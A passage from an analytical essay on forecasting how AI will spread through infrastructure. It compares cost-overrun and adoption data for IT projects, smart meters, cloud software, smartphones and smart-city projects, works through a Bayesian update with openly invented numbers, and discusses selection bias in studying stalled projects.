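A minority of projects accounts for the average IT overrun. The 18 percent of IT projects with the worst overruns exceeded their budgets by 447 percent on average, which adds about 80 percentage points to the overall average. The other 82 percent must therefore have come in slightly under budget on average. A typical IT project does not go far over budget, but a city that starts one has roughly a one-in-six chance of a very large overrun.

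Flyvbjerg attributes the low overruns in solar and wind to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels. Workers get faster at installing them, a faulty panel doesn't stop the rest, and the owner can sell electricity before the last row is in place. A nuclear plant produces nothing until nearly all of it works, and engineers who discover a problem late may have to redo much of the work.

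Single-purpose devices are like solar panels in that they can be installed a few at a time. A utility could add the same leak-detection AI to one district after another and stop if the results were poor. Integrated smart-city projects are more like a nuclear plant, because an AI that coordinates a city's power, water and traffic gives its full benefit only once all three are connected. But equipment that can be installed gradually can still need permission that can't be split into stages, as Waymo found in New York.

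These data call for caution for two reasons. First, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, argue that Flyvbjerg exaggerates transport overruns by measuring from estimates made before planners have settled what to build. Second, cost overruns are different from slow diffusion. Columbus could have kept to its budget for street kiosks that almost nobody used, and a railway can cost twice its estimate and still carry passengers for a century.

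### Four possible classes for AI

The base rate depends heavily on which past technologies a forecaster thinks AI resembles. The table compares four candidates using the logistic curve. The last column shows the share each technology would reach ten years after starting at 5 percent adoption. The cloud figures come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, and the smartphone figures from the Pew Research Center.

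| Class | Measurement | Years from 10% to 90% | Share ten years after 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated smart-city projects | European cities made less than a quarter of their planned copies | No usable growth rate | Unknown |
| Smart meters | 4.7% to 72% of US meters, 2008–2022 | 16 | 46% |
| Cloud software | 19% to 45% of EU firms, 2014–2023 | 31 | 18% |
| Smartphones | 35% to 77% of US adults, 2011–2016 | 13 | 59% |

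Software doesn't always spread faster than physical equipment. Smart meters spread almost as fast as smartphones. Cloud software needs hardly any hardware, yet it spread more slowly than either when measured by the share of firms that buy it. Many small firms had little use for it, whereas American utilities had strong reasons to buy smart meters.

"AI in infrastructure" probably spans several reference classes. Office chatbots resemble smartphones, because an employee can start using one alone. Prediction tools that arrive in a supplier's update are closer to cloud software, and an AI controller for one pump or battery is closer to a smart meter. Only an AI that runs several linked systems belongs with integrated smart-city projects, and there is no reliable growth rate for that class. A forecaster who applies the smart-city record to all four kinds of AI will be too pessimistic about most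 of them.

### A worked update

Suppose there are only two possible explanations for the stalled projects. Either the technology worked but slow procurement, weak governance and similar institutional obstacles held it back, or the technology was immature. A forecaster who initially considers the two equally likely wants to know the chance that AI will directly control equipment across much of a country's infrastructure within ten years. Assume the chance is 20 percent if the institutional explanation is true, because the obstacles are still there, and 70 percent if the technology was immature, because AI has improved so much. All of these numbers are invented.

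Before we consider the record, the forecast is the average of the two, or 45 percent. We then apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds of the first account against the second by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first account than under the second.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that institutions were the cause | Forecast for wide AI control |
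|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 45% |
| The projects stalled | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Evidence about causes | 4 | 86% | 27% |

In the second row the calculation is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40. The forecast barely moves because we would expect projects to stall whether the obstacle was institutions or immature technology. The ratio is 1.5 because projects stalled in many countries and with many kinds of equipment, which fits a shared institutional cause somewhat better. Only evidence about why projects stalled can move the forecast much. If that evidence favoured institutions by four to one, the forecast would fall from 40 to about 27 percent.

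Four to one is probably too strong for the evidence on smart cities. Adaptive traffic signals worked and still spread slowly, which favours the institutional account. But gunshot sensors missed shootings and investors turned down immature energy systems, which favours the other account. At two to one, the forecast would be about 33 percent. The evidence also has to be independent of what the forecaster has already counted, so five articles about Sidewalk Toronto do not count as five observations.

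The two-way split between institutions and immature technology is the weakest part of the exercise, because shortages of money and demand caused much of the trouble in Songdo, Masdar and Columbus and fit neither account. Suppose the forecaster ends up giving 60 percent weight to institutions, 30 percent to money and demand, and 10 percent to immature technology. If wide AI control has a 60 percent chance under the money-and-demand account, because AI may attract enough of both, the forecast is 37 percent, which is closer to where it started than to 27 percent.

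### Projects chosen because they stalled

A study of only stalled smart-city projects selects its cases by their outcome. Suppose 40 of 100 hypothetical projects stall, and a researcher who studies only those 40 finds that 36 of them, or 90 percent, had procurement disputes. If 48 of the 60 successful projects also had such disputes, then 43 percent of the projects with disputes stalled, compared with 25 percent of those without. Procurement disputes still matter in this example, but far less than the failures alone would suggest.

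Optimists about AI make the same mistake when they compare it with smartphones, which people remember because they succeeded, rather than with failures such as the 3D television. People also remember forecasts selectively. The prediction of 50 billion devices became famous, and later became known for being wrong, while few people remember Pike's modest forecast of $16 billion.

The remedy is to define the class by features knowable at the start and count every member. The 18 European Lighthouse projects and India's 100 cities come close to this. A class for AI in waterworks might consist of every control system that utilities of a certain size ordered in a given decade, including the unremarkable ones installed on time. No one seems to have compiled such a list.

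Selection also weakens the update. A forecaster who searched only for stalled projects would have found some under either account, since a few projects stall in any large programme. The likelihood ratio for the fact that they stalled would then be close to 1, and the forecast would stay at 45 percent until the forecaster had evidence about causes.
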